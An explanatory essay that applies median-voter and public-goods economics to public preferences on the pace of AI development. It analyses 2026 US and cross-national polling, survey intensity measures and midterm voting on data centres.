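# Do the people who care most about the pace of AI want it faster or slower?

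## What does it mean for an intense minority to move the average?

The pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is how soon a given level of AI capability arrives, so "one year faster" means the same capability arrives a year earlier. Companies affect the pace through their spending on research and computing, governments through regulation and subsidies, and voters through the governments they elect. People disagree about whether AI should arrive sooner or later because it affects wages, medicine, war and, in the view of some researchers, human survival.

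Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and few want it to develop faster. The first group, whatever their reasons, are the cautious majority, and the second are the pro-speed minority. These polls don't measure how much each person cares. An investor's fortune may depend on AI arriving early, and a patient with a fatal disease may hope that AI will find a treatment in time. The cautious majority also includes a fearful minority, who put a high probability on an AI catastrophe. If groups like these are small but have very large stakes, the average value of speed can be very different from its value to the typical person. Economists and political theorists have studied that gap since the 1940s, mostly in relation to public spending, and their tools also apply to the pace of AI.

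### Why a majority vote follows the median

Suppose an electorate has to settle on one pace of AI, and its members are lined up from the person who wants it slowest to the person who wants it fastest. The median voter is the person in the middle, with half of the others wanting AI slower than they do and half wanting it faster. Preferences are "single-peaked" if each voter has one favourite pace and likes other paces less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite pace beats any alternative in a simple majority vote. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) restates this result before extending it.

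In a vote between the median voter's preferred pace and a faster one, everyone who wants AI slower than the median voter does will side with the median voter, because the faster pace is even further from what they want. Together they make a majority, so the faster pace loses. By the same argument, any slower pace loses to a majority made up of the median voter and everyone who wants AI faster.

The median decides the vote, so only a voter's place in the order matters. Suppose there are five voters: one wants a given capability ten years later than now expected, one two years later, one a year later, one wants no change, and one wants it a year sooner. The median is a delay of one year and the average is a delay of 2.4 years. If the last voter instead wants it twenty years sooner, the average becomes 1.4 years sooner, but the median, and so the outcome, is still a delay of one year. Strength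 of feeling doesn't affect the outcome either, because a voter who would give up a house for their favourite pace and a voter who barely prefers theirs cast one ballot each.

In a market, people who want something more can buy more of it. Votes also have economic value, according to *The Structure of the Models*, a chapter on the theory of voting rules, but legal and moral prohibitions prevent an open market in them, so the people who care most can't openly buy extra votes.

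The median result rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI. It assumes that every voter turns out for the option they prefer, as Romer and Rosenthal (1978) spell out in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*. It also assumes that the choice lies along a single line. Somebody might want medical AI sooner and military AI later, which makes the vote multidimensional, and Caplin and Nalebuff point out that Black's conclusion then no longer follows. They prove a weaker result that, under certain conditions on how preferences vary, no alternative can win a 64 percent majority against the outcome that the mean voter likes best. Their mean voter has the average of everyone's tastes, which is not the average of what everyone would pay. The one-dimensional picture is probably good enough for a single question, such as whether the same AI should come a year sooner.

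### What it means to put a price on speed

Willingness to pay for speed is the most a person would pay for AI to arrive one year sooner. It is negative for people who would pay for delay, so someone who would pay up to $100 for AI to arrive a year later has a willingness to pay of minus $100. It measures both whether a person wants AI sooner or later and how strongly, and unlike votes, these figures can be added.

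Adding up what the pace of AI is worth to each person makes sense because it is close to what economists call a public good (or, for those who dislike it, a public bad). *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes from Syracuse University, gives the usual definition of a good that one person can enjoy without using it up for others, and that nobody can be shut out of. If AI arrives a year early, it arrives early for everybody, including the people who dreaded it. Buyers of bread each take a separate loaf, but everyone gets the same unit of a public good, so its total value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. A unit worth $4 to one person and $5 to another is worth $9 in total.

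The same notes contain an example of how a vote and a sum can give different results. Three residents, Bart, Maggie and Lisa, vote on three traffic signals. Each signal costs $300, split equally, and a resident votes yes if the signal is worth their $100 share.

| Signal at | Corner A | Corner B | Corner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Bart | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Worth to Maggie | $100 | $75 | $100 |
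| Worth to Lisa | $150 | $250 | $110 |
| Worth to all three | $300 | $375 | $260 |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The signal at corner B is worth $75 more than it costs, but it loses because most of its value falls on Lisa, who has one vote. The signal at corner C passes even though it costs $40 more than it is worth. Majority voting therefore errs in both directions. At corner B the mean valuation ($125) is above the median ($75), and at corner C the mean (about $87) is below the median ($100).

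What a person would pay depends on what they own, which matters a good deal when the stakes are life and death. Economists therefore also measure willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for a change they dislike, which isn't limited by their wealth. Someone with $50,000 who believes that faster AI would kill them can offer at most $50,000 for delay, but might not accept the faster pace for any sum. Likewise, a dying patient with no savings can pay almost nothing for speed, but might refuse a large sum to give up a treatment that was on its way. The two measures are usually close when the stakes are small. When the stakes are large, choosing between them is partly a choice about who has a right to what, because asking what the fearful would pay for delay treats the faster pace as the starting point.

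The value of a statistical life is the amount of money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure used in US policy. The rate applies to small risks and doesn't imply that anyone would accept that sum in exchange for their life.

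People who worry about AI often state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A p(doom) alone does not show how much someone would pay for a year's delay, because that depends on how much they think the delay would change the risk. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent who thinks delay would not change it has no reason, on that ground, to pay for delay. But if someone thinks a year's delay would lower their p(doom) from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would cut their own risk of death by one in a thousand, which is worth $10,000 at $10 million per statistical life. Getting AI a year sooner would be worth the same amount to a patient whose risk of death would fall by one in a thousand as a result.

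### When a vote and a sum agree

The supply of a public good is Pareto efficient if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A person's marginal valuation is what they would give up for a little more of the good. According to Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis is that, if taxes do not distort behaviour, efficiency requires the sum of individual marginal valuations to equal the marginal cost. The economist Howard Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, had already proposed finding the right amount of what he called social goods by stacking individual valuation curves on top of one another. He also treated votes as a way of finding that amount.

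Let *N* people share equally the cost *c* of one more unit of the good, so that each pays *c/N*, and let person *i* value that unit at *vᵢ*. Expansion is efficient until the valuations add up to *c*, or equivalently until their mean equals *c/N*. The median voter wants expansion until their own valuation equals *c/N*. The two stopping points coincide only if the median marginal valuation equals the mean, a condition that Cesi (2022) sets out in lecture slides on public economics. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (Bergstrom, 1981) states Bowen's theorem that majority voting is efficient if everyone bears an equal share of the tax and marginal valuations are distributed symmetrically across voters. Symmetry makes the mean and the median equal.

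Another example from the Syracuse notes shows how the condition fails. Three homeowners live on a polluted lake, and each unit of cleanup costs more than the one before. The fourth unit costs $85 and is worth $55, $10 and $20 to the three of them, or $85 in total, so four units is the efficient amount. Suppose they vote on each unit and split its cost equally. The third unit passes, two to one. The fourth would cost each of them about $28, and only the owner who values it at $55 votes for it. Cleanup stops at three units because the median valuation of the fourth is $20, below the mean of about $28. If the owner who cared most had valued that unit at $30, the valuations would have been symmetric around $20. The unit would still have lost the vote, but its total value would have been $60, less than its cost.

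In the 1979 version of *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, Bergstrom wrote that Bowen's conditions are "not likely to apply in a community with asymmetric income distribution". They can fail even when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose three people earn $20,000, $40,000 and $120,000, and each would give 1 percent of their income for the same public good. They would pay $200, $400 and $1,200. The median is $400 and the mean is $600, purely because one of them is rich. In the case of AI, high earners would pull the mean toward whichever pace they prefer. If all three people would give 1 percent of their income for delay, the mean willingness to pay for speed would be minus $600 and the median minus $400.

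So a sum of money values depends on who has the money. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Bowen assumed this difficulty away by supposing "a correct distribution of income". Paul Samuelson brought it clearly to economists' attention in 1954. In Bergstrom's example, one of two people cares twice as much as the other about a public good relative to private spending. If they have equal private consumption, the efficient choice devotes 60 percent of the community's resources to the public good. The figure rises to two-thirds if the person who cares more gets all the private consumption, and falls to a half if the other person does. Each of these answers is efficient, and economics alone gives no basis for choosing among them. An average willingness to pay for AI speed has the same limitation, because it measures what people would pay given their present wealth, not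 how much their lives would improve.

### Whether intensity should count

The economics shows that voting doesn't account for intensity, but doesn't settle whether it should. The political scientist Robert Dahl considered that question in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He described a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority nearly as large that very strongly prefers another. Dahl thought that a person who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally might find it intolerable in this case, and that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". Kendall and Carey (1968) quote the passage in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* and object that Dahl bases the exception only on the value of stability, not on any ethical ground.

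Kendall and Carey's own article opens with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people barely mind what they do, but the fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists find it easy to say Mr. Smith should have his way, since the others would give up almost nothing. They reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. Henry Mayo, another theorist they quote, disagreed with Dahl in 1960, arguing that if the choice really is between a lukewarm majority and a passionate minority of just under half, the majority should prevail.

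Mayo's position has some merit when the intensity rests on a belief about the future. Mr. Smith knows that he is tired, but an investor who expects a fortune from early AI, or a worried citizen who expects extinction from it, may be wrong, and a sum of willingness to pay counts a mistaken conviction in full. If governments set the pace by the average of what people claimed to feel, everyone would also have a reason to exaggerate, whereas a voter who exaggerates does not move the median. These are advantages of counting heads, but counting heads also gives no extra weight to an intense minority that is right.

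Dahl doubted that any constitution could solve the problem. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of unsigned student notes that the archivist does not vouch for, he held that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate reliably protects an intense minority against an apathetic majority. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, who are not necessarily the people who care most.

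In practice, intense groups have influence between elections. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, describes Dahl's picture of American government as "minorities rule", in which organised groups bargain with one another while most citizens pay little attention. Dahl thought any active and legitimate group would very probably make itself heard at some stage, and his critics called this an elite theory of democracy. AI policy therefore need not match what the median voter wants. Much depends on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, as distinct from which side they take. A cautious majority for whom AI has low salience may have less effect on policy than a much smaller group that votes, gives money and lobbies on AI alone. This describes a group's power, which can be greater or smaller than its willingness to pay would suggest.

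### Three questions and one example

Arguments about the pace of AI often conflate three questions. The first is whether the median willingness to pay for speed is negative, in which case a proposal to bring AI forward by a year would lose a majority vote. The second is whether the mean is above the median. The gap between them is the intensity skew, which is upward if the mean is higher and downward if it is lower. The third is whether the mean is above zero. If it is, the people who gain from a faster pace could in principle compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, though they might not.

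When the median is negative, the mean can be above or below it, and an upward skew can still leave the mean below zero. The only safe inference is that the skew must be upward if the median is negative and the mean is positive. Bowen's condition is stricter than a yes-or-no decision requires. If a change in pace brings no losses beyond those people already feel, the vote and the sum lead to the same decision whenever the median and the mean are on the same side of zero, however far apart they are.

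In a made-up group of 100 people, 8 would each pay *x* dollars for AI to come a year sooner, 27 would pay nothing either way, and 65 would each pay $100 for it to come a year later. If payments for a delay count as negative, the median is minus $100, because 65 of the 100 people are at that value. The mean is 0.08*x* minus $65, which is above the median for any *x* but above zero only if *x* is more than $812.50.

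When *x* is zero, nobody would pay for speed and the mean is minus $65, but the 27 indifferent people are still enough to skew the distribution upward. An upward skew therefore doesn't prove that an intense pro-speed minority exists.

Now suppose 5 of the 65 fear catastrophe and would each pay $5,000 for delay, while the other 60 still offer $100. The median stays the same, but the sum is now 8*x* minus $31,000. The mean is above the median only if *x* is more than $2,625, and above zero only if *x* is more than $3,875.

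| What each of the 8 would pay for speed | Median | Mean, nobody fearful | Mean, 5 fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$100 | −$25 | −$270 |
| $1,000 | −$100 | +$15 | −$230 |
| $3,000 | −$100 | +$175 | −$70 |
| $5,000 | −$100 | +$335 | +$90 |

At $3,000 with five fearful people, the pro-speed minority pulls the average above what the median voter wants, but the average is still negative, so the average person would rather pay for delay. Both results are correct, but reporting only the upward skew could suggest that intensity favours speed, while reporting only the negative mean could suggest that it favours caution.

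A few people at each end determine these results. If the 60 mildly cautious people doubled their offers to $200, the threshold at which the mean turns positive would rise from $3,875 to $4,625. If the 5 fearful people doubled theirs instead, it would rise to $7,000. A single person willing to pay $31,000 for speed would cancel everything these 65 would pay for delay. Measuring what people would accept in compensation, rather than what they would pay, can change the result even more. Suppose each of the five fearful people can afford to pay only $5,000 to prevent a year's speed-up but would need $50,000 in compensation to put up with it. Using the compensation figure for those five would raise the threshold to $32,000.

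Ordinary polls are badly suited to detecting this. A question that offers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" would return 65, 27 and 8 percent with or without the five fearful people. Adding a scale from "mildly" to "strongly" helps less than it seems to, since a person who would pay $200 and a person who would pay $5,000 can both tick "strongly". Kendall and Carey doubted in 1968 that such scales measure intensity in a politically meaningful way. Asking for dollar amounts creates a different problem, because a respondent who will never get a bill can name any figure, while one who expects a bill has reason to name a low one and let others pay.

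Sampling error adds to the problem. In a random poll of 1,000 adults, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population has about 50 respondents, and the usual margin of error on its size is about 1.4 percentage points. In the example, each extra person in a hundred who moves from mild caution to fear raises the break-even value of *x* by about $610, so that margin alone can shift it by more than $800 either way. This range doesn't include uncertainty about how much the fearful would pay.

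Polls estimate the average less reliably when the intense group is rarer and its stakes are larger. If one adult in 1,000 would pay $1 million to speed AI up by a year, those people add $1,000 to the population average. A random poll of 1,000 adults has roughly a 37 percent chance of reaching none of them, and if it reaches two, the estimate of their contribution doubles to $2,000. The median would barely change from one poll to the next.

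## How fast does the median voter want AI to develop?

The median American voter wants AI to develop more slowly than it does now. At least five national surveys in 2026 offered some version of the answers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", and in each one well over half of respondents, and therefore the median respondent, chose "too fast". It is much less clear how much slower the median voter would like AI to develop, or whether the median person in other countries would agree.

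### Where the median falls

The latest figures come from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Labow writes that "a quarter" thought the pace was about right, while an Associated Press story on the same poll in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27 percent. The "quarter" is probably a loose rounding, since 64, 27 and 8 add up to 99 percent. With either figure, the median adult thought AI was developing too quickly.

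Four earlier polls had similar results. Fox News surveyed 1,005 registered voters in January (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 2026), and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* gives their answers on pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February survey of 5,119 people (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov asked about pace twice within a month for *The Economist*. The higher of its two figures, 71 percent, appears in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (YouGov, 2026). *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (YouGov, 2026) covers the later poll, which had 1,604 respondents (Weimer, 2026).

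| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, Jan 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center, Feb 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | Adults | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, May 29–Jun 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, Sep 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

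The remainder is mostly people who were unsure or didn't answer. Pew's 16 percent all said they were not sure.

If 100 people matching the AP-NORC result lined up from those who want AI to develop most slowly to those who want it fastest, the cautious majority would fill the first 64 places. The median voter, in about the 50th, would be 14 places from the nearest person who is content with the current pace. That distance is 9 places on the Fox News figures and 21 on YouGov's early May figures. The median voter is therefore part of the cautious majority, but most of that majority want AI to develop even more slowly than the median voter does.

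Neither sampling error nor undecided respondents could change this result. The Fox News poll's margin of error was 3 points, a third of the drop needed to bring "too fast" down to half. Even if everyone who told Pew they were not sure wanted faster AI, 63 percent would still think it too fast. Only the Fox News poll limited its sample to registered voters, and it found the smallest cautious majority. Voters may be a little less cautious than other adults, although the poll's date or wording could also explain the difference.

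The median Democrat and the median Republican probably both think AI is developing too fast, but the Republican majority is narrow. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held this view, and the margin of error for one party is wider than the 2.9 points for the whole sample. Earlier, in May, YouGov found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said "too fast". President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two pollsters drew their samples differently, so the drop among Republicans may not be a real change.

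The size of the pro-speed minority varies more across polls, from 1 to 8 percent. This variation has little effect on the median but a large effect on the average. In the made-up group with nobody fearful, if two people wanted speed instead of eight, the break-even payment would rise from $812.50 to $3,250 each.

### How much slower

A question with three answers can't separate people who want a short delay from people who want AI to stop for good. If 20 of the 64 cautious people in the AP-NORC line wanted it stopped and the other 44 wanted a six-month delay, the median voter would want a six-month delay. If 55 of the 64 wanted it stopped, the median voter would want it stopped too, but the poll result would be the same.

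Other evidence makes the second case unlikely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16–18, in which very few Americans thought AI should stop completely and the common view was that it should slow down. That puts the median somewhere between the present pace and a complete stop, but it doesn't show how long a delay the median voter wants.

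Some people who say "too fast" may also mean that AI is moving faster than the law. RealClearPolling reports that voters in the January Fox News poll overwhelmingly thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Someone with that complaint might accept today's pace if Congress acted sooner. They would pay for delay now but perhaps not after a good law had passed, so how much they would pay for speed depends on what they expect the government to do.

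### What the wording changes

"Too fast" fell from 71 to 65 percent in three weeks between the two YouGov polls from May, but an increase in unsure respondents could explain the whole drop. "About right" and "too slow" fell as well. The three answers add up to 100 percent in the first poll and 88 percent in the second, presumably because more people could say, or did say, that they weren't sure. Among those who picked one of the three answers in the second poll, about 74 percent chose "too fast", 25 percent "about right" and 1 percent "too slow", which is close to the first poll. YouGov did not assign people at random to two versions of the question, so some of the change may still be real.

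Removing the middle answer has a bigger effect. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). About 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Six weeks later, the same polling firms offered registered voters three answers, and only 6 percent said AI was moving too slowly.

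The two results are compatible. If everyone who thought AI too fast in January would have chosen "careful", and everyone who thought it too slow would have chosen "rapid", then the remaining 35 percent must have split about 21 to 14 in favour of careful development. On that assumption, most of the people who chose "rapid" were happy with AI's pace at the time. The 20 percent who chose "rapid" is therefore a poor estimate of the pro-speed minority, and the 80 percent who chose "careful" likewise overstates the cautious majority.

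The December question also gave a reason for each choice, and the reason for speed was China. It is hard to tell how much this affected the answers. The 2025 Axios Harris poll used a similar forced choice about companies, apparently without mentioning China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 percent preferred rapid progress despite errors. This is nearly the same split Fox News found, which suggests that the lack of a middle option affected the answers more than the mention of China did. But the Harris question described the fast option as error-prone, which may have raised support for the slow option about as much as mentioning China lowered it in the Fox News poll.

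In the CBS News survey, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. These views conflict only if China continues at its present speed, because the United States would keep any lead it had if both countries slowed down equally. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important for the government's approach to AI, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. So the median American would probably accept a joint slowdown. It is unclear whether they would accept an American slowdown that let China catch up, because neither survey required that choice.

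The same problem affects medicine. Most people in the CBS News survey thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, so those who want it to slow down are not simply overlooking its benefits. But they answered separate questions about medicine and pace. People might answer differently, especially if they are ill, when asked whether they would accept a year's delay to a new cancer treatment in order to delay AI in general by a year.

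Wording can also push results toward caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. This is hard to reconcile with the CBS News finding that very few people want AI stopped. One explanation is that the institute asked about more powerful systems, which it called expert-level and superhuman AI. Another is that people who support a pause "until safety is proven" may expect the proof to come quickly. If it took twenty years, or never came, they would have agreed to something much closer to a ban than they intended. The institute's first question also combined speed with regulation, so people who mainly wanted regulation had reason to agree. Neither figure is a good estimate of the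 delay the median voter wants.

### Changes since 2023

The median American was already on the cautious side in 2023. That year the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72 percent wanted to slow down AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Three years later, AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The eight-point drop doesn't mean much because the first poll asked about something closer to a policy and the second asked for a judgement about the current pace.

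Voters have grown more worried about AI in the meantime. In Fox News polls, the share who were extremely or very worried rose by 7 points between late 2023 and December 2025, to 63 percent. The share who say "too fast" has not necessarily changed, since many of the newly worried may have thought so already.

People judge "too fast" against the pace at the time, so a stable majority could keep giving that answer even as the median voter comes to want a larger or smaller slowdown. AI systems in 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38 percent thought it was going about as expected and 8 percent more slowly. A voter who has always wanted AI to advance at half its 2023 speed would have answered "too fast" in both years, but if AI has since sped up,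 that voter is now further from what they want. Another voter may have become used to rapid progress and would now be glad to go back to a pace they disliked in 2023. They would also have answered "too fast" both times.

### Other countries

All of these polls are American. The best recent comparison between countries is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, but it is about regulation, not pace. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people online, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

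The study used a conjoint design, in which researchers show people pairs of options with randomly varied features and infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short text on AI's benefits and risks in that field. Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety from AI harms or innovation in AI. It came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

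People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Allowing for those pairs, people chose a safety proposal over an innovation proposal roughly 61 percent of the time.

Safety could win 61 percent of such pairs even if most people leaned towards innovation. This would happen if 35 people in 100 always chose safety and the other 65 chose innovation 60 percent of the time. People who feel strongly about safety let it decide every choice, while people who care less let other features decide some of theirs. The average in a conjoint experiment therefore partly reflects how strongly people feel, and unlike a majority vote it can favour a position that most people mildly oppose. Nothing in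 particular suggests that this happened here, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the median person than it might seem.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. The Chinese result was not statistically significant. If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time. The Indian result also fell just short of significance in the main analysis. Both became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights that correct for differences between the sample and the population. Those weights make the Indian estimate noisy because a few people with little education count up to 17 times as much as the average respondent.

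Careless answers may also have weakened the Indian result, since they tend to hide preferences and only 47 percent of Indian respondents passed an attention check. Carelessness doesn't explain the Chinese result, because 69 percent passed there, more than in the United States. Chinese respondents also had the highest average support for regulation of the seven countries, at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest instead that people in China and India put more weight on growth from technology, because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development.

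A world median would depend heavily on China and India, which have about four-fifths of the population of the seven countries but supplied under 30 percent of the respondents. Weighting each country by population would probably reduce the preference for safety to well below 12 points. It would probably not reverse it, because innovation did not lead in any of the seven.

Inferring views on pace from views on safety is also uncertain, since a person can want strict safety rules and still hope that AI arrives soon. In the United States, people strongly prefer safety and a majority think AI is developing too fast. If the two views go together elsewhere, the median person in China or India is closer to accepting the current pace than the median American is. The world median could then be anywhere from a mild preference for delay to no preference at all. More than half of the world's people live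 outside the seven countries, including everyone in Southeast Asia and most of Africa.

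## Which side cares more, by its answers and its votes?

In AP-NORC's September poll, eight Americans thought AI was developing too fast for every one who thought it was developing too slowly. If both sides cared equally, the average willingness to pay for speed would be negative. For the average to be zero, the pro-speed minority would have to value a faster pace about eight times as much, per person, as the cautious majority values a slower one. Graded survey answers and election results are only indirect evidence of that ratio, but they give some idea of how strongly each side feels, and about what.

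### Graded answers

Few graded questions are about pace itself. The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey included three, which 1,099 American adults answered in mid-2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Support for public campaigns to slow AI development averaged 4.88, and support for government regulation that slows it averaged 4.90, both nearly a point above the neutral 4.

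Some of that support probably comes from a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Support for such regulation averaged 4.90, so consistent answers would have put average opposition at 3.10, but it was 3.40. Reversing the opposition score and taking the midpoint of the two results puts support about three-quarters of a point above neutral. The answers also varied almost as much as if people had been spread evenly across the seven options. An average can't show whether people at the top of the scale outnumber those at the bottom by more than the sizes of the two camps would predict.

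Comparing how strongly the two sides feel requires the full distribution of answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the distribution for two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Neither survey had a question about pace. The closest questions were about new data centers (the large computing facilities that run AI) in the respondent's own area and about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. The table shows the size of each camp and what share of it chose the end of the scale, calculated from rounded percentages.

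| Annenberg question (2026) | Opposed or negative | Of these, "strongly" or "very" | In favour or positive | Of these, "strongly" or "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centers, Feb–Mar | 49% | 63% | 21% | 33% |
| Local data centers, Jun–Jul | 61% | 72% | 14% | 36% |
| AI's impact, Jun–Jul | 39% | 54% | 18% | 44% |
| AI's impact, frequent users of AI only | 29% | 45% | 29% | 55% |

By summer, opponents of local data centers were twice as likely as supporters to feel strongly. On AI's impact, the difference between pessimists and optimists was only ten points, about the margin of error for comparing groups of this size. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, optimists were more likely to feel strongly, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

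Even the wide gap over data centers is weaker evidence of a difference in intensity than it looks, because the larger camp will usually have a higher percentage of members who answer "strongly". Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve, and people on both sides answer "strongly" once they are a certain distance from neutral. If most people are opposed, the curve peaks on the opposed side, so many opponents are well past neutral, while most supporters are only just past it. A bell curve fitted to Annenberg's summer figures would put 67 percent of opponents and 41 percent of supporters in the "strongly" group. So 26 of the 36 points between the camps could arise simply because more people are opposed, without any skew in intensity. The same calculation for AI's impact gives 56 and 42 percent, slightly less even than the real figures of 54 and 44.

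Going by these answers, the cautious side has many more people with strong feelings, but the typical cautious person doesn't clearly feel more strongly about AI than the typical enthusiast.

### What a scale leaves out

An answer of "strongly" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of caring. If "somewhat" counts as 1 and "strongly" as 2, no camp's average can be more than twice another's, even if one camp cares eight times as much. A higher score for "strongly" would allow larger differences, but the choice of score would be arbitrary.

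Respondents also use rating scales differently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that some people rate everything generously and others harshly, and that ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale. They instead used forced choices, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from a short list. This method shows which items matter more to a respondent, but not which respondents care more overall, because an indifferent person and a terrified one make the same number of choices.

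A survey can also give each respondent a limited number of points to spend across several issues. In the quadratic version, casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² points, so one vote takes 1 point, two take 4 and ten take 100. Someone with 100 points could cast ten votes on AI and none on anything else, or two votes on each of 25 issues. The tenth vote on AI takes 19 points, so people will cast it only if AI matters far more to them than anything else on the list. This discourages exaggeration and distinguishes between people who would all have ticked "strongly".

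But everyone gets the same number of points. An investor with $100 million at stake and a worker with $10,000 would each cast ten votes if AI outweighed all their other concerns. The points therefore measure how much a person cares about AI relative to their other concerns, which is closer to salience than to willingness to pay.

### How much AI weighed in the midterms

Two polls gave very different results on how much AI or data centers influenced votes in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

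The two results are compatible if Cygnal's respondents chose one main reason from a list while NBC's rated each factor separately, because NBC's respondents could then call any number of factors crucial. CBS News (2026) found that corruption and the cost of living were each a major factor for about nine in ten voters. If nine in ten cared about the cost of living and 56 percent cared about data centers, at least 46 percent cared about both. That is at least four-fifths of the voters who cared about data centers. Many of them may have seen the two as a single issue, since they blame data centers for higher electricity bills.

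It is also unclear how much the NBC figure reflects views on AI. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as one about data centers, while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes it as one about AI and data centers together. Earlier evidence suggests that AI on its own is a low priority for the public. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, Trippenbach and colleagues found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

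Voters can call data centers crucial whether they support or oppose them, so the 23 percent could include people on both sides. In the NBC poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The other 24 percent didn't say so, and in principle they could include every voter who called data centers crucial. The best single measure of which side's voters are more committed would be a breakdown of the "crucial" group by whether they expect AI to help or harm, but the toplines don't include one.

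Annenberg's figures allow a rough guess. If the "crucial" voters split like people with strong views on local data centers, about 21 percent of the electorate would be committed opponents and 2 percent committed supporters. If they split like people with very negative and very positive views of AI's impact, the figures would be about 17 and 6 percent. The cautious side would have more committed voters in both cases, but its lead would be about 11 points based on views of AI's impact, compared with 19 based on views of data centers.

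Their votes give reason to doubt that all these voters were as committed as "crucial" implies. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but voted predominantly for Republican candidates, whose party leader, President Trump, had championed data centers. Some of those candidates had moved away from Trump's position by then, so their supporters didn't always have to choose between their party and their opposition to data centers. But those who did have to choose usually seem to have chosen their party.

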